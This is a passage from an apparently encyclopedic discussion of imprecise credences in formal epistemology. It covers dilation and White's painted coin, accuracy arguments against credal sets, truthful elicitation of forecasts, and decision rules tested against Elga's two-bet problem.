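If *s* is 2, the middle of the range always equals the probability from Laplace's rule. After seven heads in ten tosses, the agent would pay up to $58.33 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, and would sell it for $75 or more.

The model can be applied even to the stranger's bag if the agent assumes that the order of the objects is irrelevant, which is doubtful there. Two of the first three objects were toothpaste, so with an *s* of 2 her credence that the next one will be toothpaste runs from 0.4 to 0.8. This range is the same whether she sorts the objects into toothpaste and everything else, or into toothpaste, animals and other things. Laplace's rule, extended to more than two kinds, would give 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

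The justification for any particular *s* is less clear. The same bag gives a range of 0.5 to 0.75 if *s* is 1, and about 0.15 to 0.92 if *s* is 10. Including several values still requires choosing the largest, which determines the range. Without an upper limit on *s*, inertia returns. If *s* is a million, 700 heads in 1,000 tosses leave the agent with a range from 0.0007 to 0.9997.

One argument for a small *s* is that the resulting range covers the answers several standard priors give. With an *s* of 2 and seven heads in ten tosses, the range includes both 0.667 from the uniform prior and 0.682 from Beta(½, ½). But this argument only works for someone who already trusts those priors. Bradley, discussing the equivalent number in Carnap's formula, suggests that how quickly people jump to conclusions may be a matter of "epistemic taste".

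Choosing *s* also commits an agent to a view about how likely the first two tosses are to match, even if she has none and the starting range is 0 to 1. With an *s* of 2, every function in the set gives a probability of at least 2/3 to a match. An agent who says she knows nothing about the coin would therefore pay up to 66.67 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the tosses match. With an *s* of 100, she would pay only up to about 50.50 dollars. If she does have a view about how likely a match is, she can use it to choose *s*.

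The model is also fragile when observations can be wrong. One function in the set with an *s* of 2 starts by giving heads a probability of 0.0001. One observed head raises this to 0.33. But if a camera records the toss and misreports 1 per cent of results, a report of heads raises it to only about 0.003, because under this function the report is more likely to be an error than a real head. The set contains functions that start even closer to 0, so the lower limit stays at 0 after any number of such reports, and the upper limit likewise stays at 1. The agent can fix this by starting with a slightly narrower range, such as 0.05 to 0.95, but then she needs a reason for those limits as well as for *s*.

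### White's painted coin

Evidence can also make a credence wider. The builder was exactly 0.6 confident that her permit would arrive by Monday, and had no idea whether this was connected with the arrival of her timber. Learning whether the timber has arrived will make her opinion about the permit less definite, whatever the answer. Her credence in the permit will widen to between 0.43 and 0.86 if the timber has arrived, and to the whole range from 0 to 1 if it hasn't.

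Roger White devised a more striking case, in which the starting credence comes from a known chance. He picks a proposition, X. He knows whether it is true, but you know nothing about it. He paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes X on one side and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with X facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

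Let *x* be the probability that one of the functions in your credal set gives to X. The coin shows X if it lands heads and X is true, or if it lands tails and X is false. The toss doesn't depend on X, so:

P(coin shows X) = ½ × x + ½ × (1 − x) = ½

P(heads | coin shows X) = (½ × x) / ½ = x

The new probability of heads is therefore *x*, the old probability of X. If the coin shows the negation of X instead, it is 1 − *x*.

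| Probability of X | Heads, before you look | Heads, if the coin shows X | Heads, if it shows not-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Since you know nothing about X, your set contains every value of *x* from 0 to 1. Whichever face you see, your credence in heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Dilation can also happen when your credence in X covers a narrower range. If it ran from 0.1 to 0.8, your credence in heads would become 0.1 to 0.8 or 0.2 to 0.9, depending on the face.

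White objects that seeing the face tells you nothing about how the coin landed, because you have no idea whether X is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the face is irrelevant only if X has a probability of exactly 1/2. Someone who was sure of X would rightly conclude that the coin had landed heads. People with different precise credences in X would agree on the probability of heads before the toss and disagree after seeing the face, without any of them making a mistake.

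This is a good defence of each function's change, but it leaves open whether one person with no opinion about X should end up in the same position as a divided group. A precise Bayesian who applies the principle of indifference to X keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads, and many people will find that more sensible. But she reaches that result by treating her ignorance of X as if it were a balanced opinion, and defenders of credal sets reject that step.

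### Knowing in advance that an opinion will go

White also argues that dilation violates van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, according to which your present credence should match the credence you expect to have later, once you have learned more. Before you look at the painted coin, you know that your credence in heads will become 0 to 1 whatever you see. By the reflection principle, it should therefore be 0 to 1 already, but that would ignore the fact that the coin is fair, contrary to the Principal Principle.

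Joyce replies that the state you end up in depends on what you see. The functions that gave X a high probability will give heads a high probability if the coin shows X and a low one if it shows not-X. The two credal sets have the same range for heads but are mirror images, so there is no single future state of belief for you to adopt now. Each function also obeys the reflection principle, because the average of *x* and 1 − *x* is 1/2.

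Joyce is right that the sets differ, and using a precise prior doesn't conceal an inconsistency here, but the result is still somewhat odd. You already know that after looking, you will pay nothing for a ticket that pays 100 dollars on heads and will not sell it for less than 100. It is hard to see why prices based on more information should be so much less useful than your present ones. Schoenfield's detective was in the same position before she learned which suspect was in Cell 1.

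### Losing opinions without numbers

Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that something very similar to dilation happens to an agent who has no numerical credences, only opinions about which propositions she is more confident in. In their example, one coin is fair, and the other, which has a black side and a grey side, has an unknown bias. The agent is equally confident in heads and tails, but has no view about how black compares with grey. Someone tosses both coins and tells her either "heads if and only if black" or "heads if and only if grey".

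Eva and Stern assume that after learning E, she compares any two propositions as she previously compared "E and the one" with "E and the other". Suppose she learns "heads if and only if black" and is still equally confident in heads and tails. Then:

1. She must already have been equally confident in "heads and black" and "tails and grey", the two ways in which the news could be true.
2. Add the possibility "heads and grey" to each. The results are simply "heads" and "grey", so she was equally confident in those.
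3. Add "tails and black" to each instead. The results are "black" and "tails", so she was equally confident in those too.
4. She was equally confident in heads and tails, so she must also have been equally confident in black and grey. But she had no view about how they compared.

So she has to give up her opinion that heads and tails are equally likely, and the same reasoning applies if she learns "heads if and only if grey". Steps 2 and 3 assume that two equally likely possibilities remain equally likely when the same possibility is added to each. Rejecting this assumption makes things worse, because she can then lose her opinion about the fair coin just by learning how the *other* coin landed.

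Eva and Stern see three plausible responses and don't choose between them. The agent can stop treating heads and tails as equally likely, even though she knows the coin is fair. She can form an opinion about black and grey without evidence. Or she can keep her present opinion about heads and tails while knowing that she will lose it, which violates a comparative version of the reflection principle. They suggest that this violation may be less serious than it sounds. Ignoring a better-informed judgement seems plainly wrong, but she isn't doing that, because her future self will have no judgement about heads and tails.

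The result weakens White's objection as a reason to reject credal sets in particular, since any theory that lets people suspend judgement faces much the same choice. It doesn't affect precise Bayesians, who were always willing to call black and grey equally likely. Credal sets do have one extra problem, which is that an agent who knows only that the first coin favours heads loses that opinion as well when she updates her credal set. Eva and Stern describe comparative opinions that would let her keep it.

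### Can free information be harmful?

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for an agent who has precise credences and maximises expected value. She can choose the best action given what she learns, and on average this is at least as good as taking the same action whatever she learns.

Dilation can give you a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose White offers you a ticket for 45 dollars that pays 100 dollars if his painted coin landed heads. Before you look at the coin, the ticket's expected value is 50 dollars under every probability function in your set, so you expect to gain 5 dollars by buying it. After you look, its expected value ranges from 0 to 100 dollars across the set. If you judge each option by its lowest expected value, you will now refuse the ticket. You can foresee this, so you would pay up to 5 dollars not to see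 the coin.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele examined cases like this in 2016, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think part of Good's theorem survives. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar 2026) shows that a cautious agent can avoid the loss if she chooses a complete plan before the information arrives and her options include ignoring it. The lowest expected value of her best plan is then at least as high as that of the best action without the information. With White's coin, the plan "buy the ticket whichever face shows" has an expected gain of 5 dollars under every function, so looking does no harm.

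She is protected only if she keeps to the plan. Once she sees the face, the same cautious rule requires her to refuse the ticket, and the theorem gives her no reason to break it.

It also fails if she has to react to what she learns. In Iskandar's example, an agent can do nothing, or bet 1 dollar at even odds that two hidden results match. For all she knows, they always match or never do. If she sees neither result, she does nothing and loses nothing. Seeing one result doesn't help her predict whether they match. But if she must bet when that result comes out one way and must not bet when it comes out the other way, she loses half a dollar on average in the worst case.

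Caution can also make information worth *more*. Suppose an agent gains 1 dollar for guessing correctly which of two boxes holds a prize and loses 1 dollar for guessing wrongly. If her credence is precise, learning the answer first is worth 1 dollar when she thinks the boxes equally likely and less otherwise. If she is cautious and her credence is vacuous, she judges each box by its worst case, a loss of 1 dollar, so the answer is worth 2 dollars to her. If she can toss a fair coin to decide, as Raiffa recommended for Ellsberg's urn, she can guarantee an average result of 0, and the answer is worth only 1 dollar.

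These differences affect decisions about research. Iskandar applies the calculations to a published model of a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. The credal set combines different estimates of how well the treatment works, how often patients go into hospital and how many die there. Under the standard estimates, removing all uncertainty before choosing a treatment would be worth about 329 pounds per patient. Across the set, this value ranges from 84 to 514 pounds, and for a cautious decision-maker it is about 189 pounds. If research were worthwhile only when this value exceeded 250 pounds, it would be justified under the standard estimates but not under some other functions in the set. At a threshold of 50 pounds, it would be justified under every function, so nobody would need to choose between them.

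## Whether an imprecise credence can be accurate

We can also judge credal sets by how close they come to the truth. If it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain was more accurate than one of 0.6, and a credence of 1 would have been perfect. Joyce and many other philosophers think that accuracy is the basic goal of credences, and that every rule of rational belief, including rules about evidence, is a means to it. Joyce also thinks that some evidence requires an imprecise credence. Several recent theorems suggest that these two views conflict.

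### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of a credence's accuracy is the *Brier score*, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. It is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain gets a penalty of 0.3², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't.

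If a forecaster's credence in rain is *p* and she announces *x*, her expected penalty is:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on *x*, and it is smallest when *x* equals *p*. If her credence is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 from announcing 0.7, 0.22 from announcing 0.8 and 0.30 from announcing 1. A score is *strictly proper* if anyone with a precise credence expects that credence to score better than every alternative. A penalty equal to the unsquared gap is not strictly proper. Under that penalty, she would expect 0.42 from announcing 0.7 and only 0.30 from announcing 1, so she would do best to exaggerate.

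Accuracy also provides a defence of the probability axioms that doesn't involve betting. The agent who fell for the Dutch book had credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. Her penalties add up to 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if it is false. With credences of 0.725 and 0.275, the penalties would have been about 0.1513 and 1.0513. The second pair *dominates* the first, meaning it is at least as accurate whatever the truth is and more accurate in at least one case. Joyce argued in 1998 that, on any reasonable measure of accuracy, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set.

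### Schoenfield's coin

It is less obvious how to score the accuracy of a range than of a single probability. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) argues that no acceptable measure of accuracy could justify requiring imprecise credences. In its example, you know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95, and defenders of imprecision think your credence should cover that whole range.

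She assumes that accuracy is a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and that small changes in a precise credence make only small changes in its accuracy. She also assumes that nothing dominates a coherent state of belief, precise or imprecise. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The range has some accuracy if the coin lands heads, say 0.75.
2. As a precise credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads goes from 0 to 1 without jumps. So some precise credence also has an accuracy of 0.75.
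3. If the range and that credence differed in accuracy when the coin landed tails, one would dominate the other, contrary to the assumption.
4. So the two are equally accurate however the coin lands.
5. The pursuit of accuracy cannot require a state of belief if some alternative is always at least as accurate.
6. So it cannot require the range.

If accuracy is 1 minus the Brier penalty, the matching credence in this example is 0.5. A precise Bayesian could reject the assumption that nothing dominates an imprecise state. But Schoenfield's opponents think every credal set is the right response to some possible evidence, so they can hardly say that some credal sets are dominated.

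They might reply that the accuracy of a range isn't a number. Schoenfield has a second argument for this case, which assumes that accuracy depends only on your credences and on what is true. The range from 0.05 to 0.95 applies to tails as well as heads, so it must be equally accurate whichever way the coin lands. The same goes for a credence of 0.5. The range is therefore never more accurate than 0.5, because if it were more accurate when the coin landed heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin landed tails, and would dominate 0.5.

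This argument also works in reverse, which causes trouble even for people who say only that imprecise credences are *permitted*. A credence of 0.5 is never more accurate than the range, and this remains true if you know that the coin is fair. Accuracy then can't explain why someone who knows this must have a credence of 0.5, as the Principal Principle requires. You could avoid the problem by saying that precise credences dominate imprecise ones, but accuracy would then forbid imprecision altogether. Schoenfield concludes that if imprecise credences are rational, rationality involves more than the pursuit of accuracy. (She had defended them in 2012 for people who cannot process all their evidence, but by 2017 she doubted that credal sets were the right way to represent such people's opinions.)

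### From coins to dice

Schoenfield's first argument covers only a proposition and its negation. If you also have opinions about whether the coin is fair, there are four possibilities, and a range and a precise credence that tie in one of them could each be more accurate than the other elsewhere. Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, solve this problem by scoring each proposition separately and assuming that overall accuracy depends only on the separate scores. They can then find a matching precise credence for each proposition.

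But the matching credences may not be coherent. Suppose you know nothing about the bias of a four-sided die or of a five-sided one, and your credence in each face of each die runs from 0 to 1. Let *r* be the precise credence that is exactly as accurate as that range. The matching credences add up to 1 only if *r* is 1/4 for the first die and 1/5 for the second. It can't be both, so the matching credences are incoherent for at least one die. Some coherent credences dominate them, and therefore dominate your imprecise state. For example, if *r* is 1/2, the credences matching your state for the four-sided die have a total Brier penalty of 1, whichever face lands up. Credences of 1/4 in each face have a penalty of 0.75.

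The table lists Schoenfield's result and three more from Berger and Das. The first three results in the table also assume that the measure scores precise credences in the ordinary way, without jumps.

| Opinions covered | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A proposition and its negation | Accuracy is a number; nothing dominates a coherent state | Some precise credence is exactly as accurate as the range |
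| Any number of possibilities | Accuracy is a number; no range beats another both when the proposition is true and when it is false; overall accuracy depends only on the separate scores | Some precise credences are exactly as accurate, but may be incoherent |
| Any number of possibilities | As in the row above, and nothing dominates a coherent state | Coherent credences do not always dominate incoherent ones |
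| The same range for each of *n* possibilities | Any two states are comparable in accuracy, which need not be a number; accuracy depends only on credences and truth; nothing dominates a coherent state | A credence of 1/*n* in each possibility is exactly as accurate |

The third result is the most damaging. It forces a defender of imprecision to give up either Joyce's accuracy argument for the probability axioms or the assumption that nothing dominates a coherent credal set.

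The assumption most open to question is that overall accuracy depends only on the separate scores. Berger and Das themselves describe a problem with it. If a set of coherent functions has values for heads from 0.2 to 0.8, adding an incoherent function that gives both heads and tails 0.8 doesn't change the range for either, so the assumption implies that the accuracy stays the same too. They suggest excluding the enlarged set by also requiring each function in a set to be a rational credence function in some situation. But defenders of credal sets already have a reason to reject the assumption, because separate ranges can leave out how two probabilities are related, as they do for Ellsberg's three-colour urn. That reason doesn't apply to Schoenfield's coin, because there the range for heads determines the whole set.

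### Aiming at chance instead of truth

Carr (2015), in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, shows how to derive a requirement to have imprecise credences by changing the target of accuracy. Credences count as accurate if they are close to the *chances*, and only the chances that the evidence leaves open matter. Carr also denies that a range of credences has a single degree of accuracy, because its nearest and furthest members are at different distances from the chance. Similarly, a flat can be near one end of a campus and far from the other, and either distance might matter to someone who works there.

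Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The table shows the distances for each possible chance, in that order.

| Credence in heads | Distance to nearest member | Distance to furthest member |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 |

Carr's rule first eliminates any state that another state dominates on the nearest distance, which removes 0.5. It then compares the remaining states on the furthest distance, which removes the range from 0 to 1. This leaves the range from 0.2 to 0.8, as defenders of imprecision want. But if the furthest distance came first, 0.5 would win, and Carr gives no independent reason for putting the nearest distance first.

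The rule also has to be revised. If someone has already tossed a fair coin out of your sight, the chance of heads is now 0 or 1, so the rule would require a range from 0 to 1, where 0.5 seems right. Carr fixes this by allowing credences to be judged by the chances at other times. But if a witness who is 90 per cent reliable then tells you that the coin landed heads, you still can't exclude tails, and Carr accepts that the theory can't properly reflect the testimony. Carr criticises the view that imprecision is required, but offers this theory as the best case for it.

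### Other ways to score a set

Jason Konek keeps truth as the target and drops the assumption that nothing dominates a coherent state. His penalty for a credal set is a weighted average of the penalties of its most accurate and least accurate members. Let α be the weight on the most accurate member. For a range that extends a distance *d* on either side of 0.5, the Brier version of the penalty is:

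α(0.5 − d)² + (1 − α)(0.5 + d)²

If α is above 1/2, this is smallest when *d* is α − 0.5, which gives the range from 1 − α to α. If α is 0.75, the range from 0.25 to 0.75 has a penalty of about 0.19 however the coin lands, compared with 0.25 for a credence of exactly 0.5. So the score can favour imprecision. But the width of the best range depends on α and not on the evidence, as Carr objects. The range has a lower penalty than 0.5 even if you know that the coin is fair. Builes and colleagues point out that someone with these values would have trouble explaining why anyone should ever be precise.

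Joyce would instead stop measuring the accuracy of imprecise states with a single number. On one version, the accuracy of a set is the set of its members' accuracies, and one state is better than another only if all its members do better. Builes and colleagues give the example of Delia, who is 10 per cent confident that there is intelligent life on other planets but would enjoy being more confident. She has no accuracy-based reason to avoid widening her credence to the range from 0 to 1, or then narrowing it to 0.9, so she can become confident that such life exists without any new evidence.

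Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, keep numerical scores but reject *strict immodesty*, the requirement that a rational person regard only her own credences as rational on grounds of accuracy. In their example, Jules is 0.9 confident of rain and Jim is 0.901. It seems excessive to insist that each consider the other irrational. They require only that a rational person not regard her own state as worse than another. She can then have an imprecise credence while admitting that some precise credence is just as accurate, and choose the imprecise one because it fits her evidence better. This is a sensible answer to Schoenfield's ties, but it does not answer the third result in the table, on which some precise credences are better than the imprecise state.

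### Educated guesses

Builes and colleagues test credences by the guesses they allow when someone has to choose between possible answers, rather than by scores. You may guess an answer unless you are more confident of another one. With a credal set, you are more confident of another answer only if every function in the set gives that other answer a higher probability.

Suppose your credence in rain is 0.4, and you must guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. You should guess heads. If you widened your credence to the range from 0.3 to 0.7 without any new evidence, you could guess either. By your present standards, the change can only lead you to worse guesses, so you have a reason not to make it. (This is a deliberate change of opinion, unlike the dilation that evidence can cause.)

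Suppose you start with the range from 0.3 to 0.7. Narrowing it to 0.4 only removes some of the guesses you were allowed to make. You did not regard the remaining guesses as worse, so accuracy gives you no reason not to narrow. This blocks Delia's first step, but would allow her second if she had started with the full range.

The test is attractive because it protects a credence of 0.5 in a fair coin from arbitrary widening. But the argument depends heavily on forcing people to answer, and defenders of imprecision think that someone with unspecific evidence should be able to decline. Builes and colleagues considered allowing abstention and found that precise credences then stop being uniquely best by their own standards. For example, someone who would abstain on both of two very unlikely events, such as snow in New York in July and in September, could swap her credences in them without changing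 any guess.

### Getting an honest range from a forecaster

A related problem is how to pay a forecaster so that she reports a credal set honestly. The Brier score does this for precise credences. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved that no score expressed as a single number is strictly proper for forecasts that consist of a lower and an upper probability.

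Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a similar result for credal sets. They require that an honest report have at least as high an expected payment as any other under every function in the forecaster's set, and a higher one under at least one function. A short argument shows why no payment rule can do this:

1. A forecaster with a vacuous credence in rain has one function in her set that is certain of rain and another that is certain of no rain.
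2. For honesty to be best under both, the report "0 to 1" must pay at least as much as any other report, whether or not it rains.
3. So a forecaster whose credence is exactly 0.7 can never lose by reporting "0 to 1", and has no positive incentive to report 0.7.

Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. The user receives a range, randomly draws a weight for each end, acts on the weighted average and pays the forecaster a share of the proceeds. The forecaster knows in advance only how likely each weighting is. Suppose her range is 0.6 to 0.8, every weighting is equally likely and the user's losses follow the Brier score. If she reports 0.7, the user will always act on 0.7. But she would judge 0.6 to be the right figure when all the weight falls on the lower end, and 0.8 when it all falls on the upper end. Reporting 0.7 therefore adds about 0.003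 to the loss she expects on average, while honestly reporting the range adds nothing.

The method works only if the forecaster evaluates her prospects using the weights the user draws at random. Someone who suspends judgement between 0.6 and 0.8 has no obvious reason to adopt those weights, even temporarily. If she does, the method gives her an incentive to be honest but doesn't make her range accurate.

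### Which view should give way?

Joyce's combination of views is in serious difficulty, but the theorems don't determine which of the two views he should drop. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler say that Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb would keep accuracy as the goal and treat the results as a further reason to reject imprecise credences. Schoenfield's conclusion is conditional, so someone already convinced that unspecific evidence calls for an imprecise credence can use it to argue that accuracy isn't all that matters.

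The second response is stronger than it may appear, because accuracy doesn't settle which *precise* credence to have either. For a coin of unknown bias, a credence of 0.5 in heads has a Brier penalty of 0.25 however the coin lands, while 0.7 has a penalty of 0.09 on heads and 0.49 on tails. Neither dominates the other, and a person with either credence expects it to be more accurate than the other. Anyone who thinks the evidence supports 0.5 therefore needs another principle, such as indifference or a preference for limiting the worst penalty. If such a principle can favour 0.5 over 0.7, accuracy alone doesn't rule out a principle that favours a range over 0.5 when the two are equally accurate.

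The obvious principle for requiring imprecise credences is that a belief should be no more specific than the evidence for it, but this principle still lacks an argument. Joyce might have hoped to derive it from the pursuit of accuracy, but the theorems make that unlikely to work. They are less of a problem for the claim that imprecise credences are merely permitted, since a tie in accuracy between a precise and an imprecise credence is no reason to forbid either. Defenders of that claim can say that knowing a coin is fair requires a credence of 0.5 because the evidence specifies the chance, rather than because 0.5 is sure to be closer to the truth.

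## Choosing when the probabilities in the set disagree

An agent with a precise credence can choose by maximising expected value. If she has a credal set instead, each function in the set assigns an expected value to each action, and the best action may differ from one function to another. Suppose her credence that the stranger's next object will be toothpaste ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. She can take 40 dollars in cash or one of three tickets. The table shows what each option pays, in dollars, and its lowest and highest expected value across the set.

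| Option | If toothpaste | If something else | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ticket on toothpaste | 100 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Ticket against toothpaste | 0 | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Reduced ticket on toothpaste | 90 | 0 | 9 | 72 |

Under the *worst-case rule*, also called maximin, she chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is the cash. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the best-known version in 1989. Under the best-case rule, she compares the highest expected values instead and chooses the ticket against toothpaste.

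Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits an option if at least one function in the set ranks it at least as high as every alternative. The full ticket on toothpaste passes because it is best if toothpaste has a probability of 0.5 or more, and the ticket against passes because it is best at 0.5 or less. The cash fails, since one of those two tickets is always worth at least 50 dollars. (Levi adds a further test, which depends on the agent's values, for choosing among the options that pass.)

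*Maximality* permits an option unless some single alternative beats it under every probability function in the set. The cash passes this test because the full ticket on toothpaste beats it only if the probability of toothpaste is above 0.4, and the ticket against toothpaste beats it only if that probability is below 0.6. The reduced ticket fails because the full ticket is better under every function.

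Chandler also lists a looser rule, *interval dominance*, which excludes an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. The rule permits even the reduced ticket, whose highest expected value of 72 is more than 40. That is a good reason to reject it, because the full ticket pays more if the object is toothpaste and the same if it isn't.

The *midpoint rule* replaces the range from 0.1 to 0.8 with a credence of 0.45, so the agent chooses the ticket against toothpaste, which has an expected value of 55 dollars. A weighted rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages each option's lowest and highest expected values, giving more weight to the lowest the more cautious the agent is. If the lowest value gets three-quarters of the weight, the ticket against toothpaste is worth only 37.50 dollars, and the agent takes the cash.

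The same rules apply to Ellsberg's three-colour urn, where the credence in black runs from 0 to 2/3. His subjects often chose bet 1 (on red) over bet 2 (on black), and bet 4 (on black or yellow) over bet 3 (on red or yellow).

| Rule | Options it permits in the toothpaste example | Ellsberg's bets |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Cash | Requires 1 and 4 |
| Best case | Ticket against | Requires 2 and 3 |
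| E-admissibility | Either full ticket | Permits any combination |
| Maximality | Cash or either full ticket | Permits any combination |
| Interval dominance | All four | Permits any combination |
| Midpoint | Ticket against | Indifferent, so permits any combination |
| Weighted, three-quarters on the worst case | Cash | Requires 1 and 4 |

The midpoint rule permits Ellsberg's choices only as a way of breaking ties. If the prize for black rose by a dollar, the rule would require a bet on black, even though a person who dislikes unknown chances would still prefer red. E-admissibility and maximality permit both that preference and the opposite one.

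### Elga's two bets

A rule can give sensible advice about each of two choices and still let an agent do badly overall. Elga's argument against imprecise credences uses two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. The table gives the results in dollars, with *p* as the credence in rain.

| Bets accepted | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −10 | +15 | 15 − 25p |
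| B only | +15 | −10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent decides about bet A and then immediately about bet B. She knows from the start that she will be offered both, her opinion about rain doesn't change in between, and she cares only about money.

If she has a precise credence, she will accept at least one bet. Bet A is worth accepting if her credence in rain is at most 0.6, and bet B if it is at least 0.4. Every number meets at least one of these conditions. (At exactly 0.6 she is indifferent about A, but then she definitely wants B.)

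Now suppose her credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of A runs from −5 to 12.50 dollars, and that of B from −7.50 to 10 dollars. If she applies E-admissibility or maximality to each bet separately, both are optional, so she may refuse both and miss a certain gain of 5 dollars. A narrower range doesn't protect her, because someone can adjust the bets to fit. If her credence ran from 0.45 to 0.55, for example, bets that win 13 dollars or lose 12 would create the same problem.

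Elga thinks a perfectly rational agent would never refuse both bets. He admits he has no further argument for this and asks readers to imagine someone refusing both. He challenges defenders of imprecise credences to find a rule that forbids refusing both but leaves B optional when nobody offers A.

The midpoint rule forbids refusing both bets, but Elga objects that it defeats the purpose of having a range of probabilities. Under the rule, a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the item is toothpaste is worth exactly 45 dollars. If the evidence is too unspecific to justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly 45 dollars.

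Another proposal is that acting on a credence narrows it. An agent who refuses A would end up with a credence in rain between 0.6 and 0.8, and would then accept B. Suppose, though, that her credence in rain permits her to wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. On this proposal, putting on the poncho would make her confident of rain, and putting on the jacket would make her confident of dry weather. Elga rejects the proposal because her choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

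She could instead keep her credence, plan to accept B if she refuses A, and follow the plan. A similar proposal is that refusing A and refusing B are each acceptable, but the sequence of refusing both is not. Elga answers both proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, Sally is offered B after refusing A. In another, she is offered B without ever having been offered A. Her beliefs are the same in both situations, and so are the financial results of accepting or refusing B, so Elga thinks she cannot be required to accept B in one and free to refuse it in the other. If she dislikes breaking plans, she cares about something other than money. If she doesn't, he sees no reason why rationality would require her to keep them.

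### Is refusing both bets a mistake?

Levi had considered a similar case and accepted the result. He thought people need not use the same probability function to maximise expected value in separate decisions, and that requiring this would make their judgements too rigid over time. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them.

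If the agent cares only about how much money she ends up with, missing a certain 5 dollars by refusing both bets is as bad as losing 5 dollars, so refusing can't be defended well just by saying that she loses nothing she already had.

A better defence is based on what she can choose at each moment. When she refuses A, she can still accept B, and accepting only B has the highest expected value if the probability of rain is above 0.6. By the time she refuses B, the certain 5 dollars is no longer available. As Chandler points out, she never has a direct choice between both bets and neither, so she doesn't break the rule against choosing an option that is certain to do worse than another.

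This shows that neither refusal is a mistake on its own. But she knew the whole sequence in advance and could have avoided the result without giving anything up, so Elga still has reason to call refusing both a mistake. His claim that no plausible rule for credal sets can forbid refusing both is harder to defend.

### Looking ahead with the worst-case rule

The worst-case rule seems at first to fail, because if her credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet alone has a negative lowest expected value and she would refuse it. But she knows about both bets and can predict how she will respond to the second. The table gives her lowest expected total in dollars and follows a calculation in Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016).

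| First choice | If she then accepts B | If she then refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts A | 5 | −5 |
| Refuses A | −7.50 | 0 |

She can see that she will accept B if she accepts A, and refuse B if she refuses A. Her first choice is therefore between a guaranteed 5 dollars and nothing, so she accepts A and then B.

Chandler proves that the worst-case rule forbids refusing both bets, whatever the agent's range of probabilities for rain. If her lowest probability of rain is above 0.4, she will accept B even after refusing A. Otherwise, the worst expected result of refusing A is at most 0, while the worst expected result of accepting it is at least 5 dollars, so she accepts A. The proof assumes that she knows her credal set, knows that her opinion about rain won't change, and expects to choose rationally later and to remember what she did about A.

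Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich independently made the same point, which Elga (2012) accepted in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. The comparison with Sally isn't a problem for the rule either, because the rule requires her to refuse B whether she has turned down A or never heard of it. It requires her to accept B only if she already holds A, because B then turns a risky position into a certain gain.

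Under the more permissive rules, an agent who looks ahead may still refuse both bets. Chandler considers an agent whose credal set contains one function that is certain of rain and another that is certain of dry weather. E-admissibility leaves B optional whatever she does with A, so she may consider herself equally likely to accept or refuse B. Under the function that is certain of rain, the expected value is −$2.50 if she accepts A and $7.50 if she refuses it. She may therefore refuse A and then refuse B as well. (Chandler prints the figures for the other function, under which accepting A is better, but the conclusion is correct.) Maximality and interval dominance permit everything that E-admissibility does, so they have the same problem.

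In the errata, Elga also withdrew his claim that the midpoint rule makes people bet as if they had precise credences, after Sarah Moss pointed out that it doesn't. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls and the agent knows only that at least 40 are white and any others are red or blue. Her credences in red, in blue and in "red or blue" each range from 0 to 0.6. Under the midpoint rule, a ticket that pays 100 dollars on any of the three is therefore worth 30 dollars to her. She would buy separate tickets on red and on blue for a total of 60 dollars and sell a ticket on "red or blue" for 30. The payouts always cancel out, so she is certain to lose 30 dollars. This is a more serious objection to the rule than Elga's original one.

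### The price of caution

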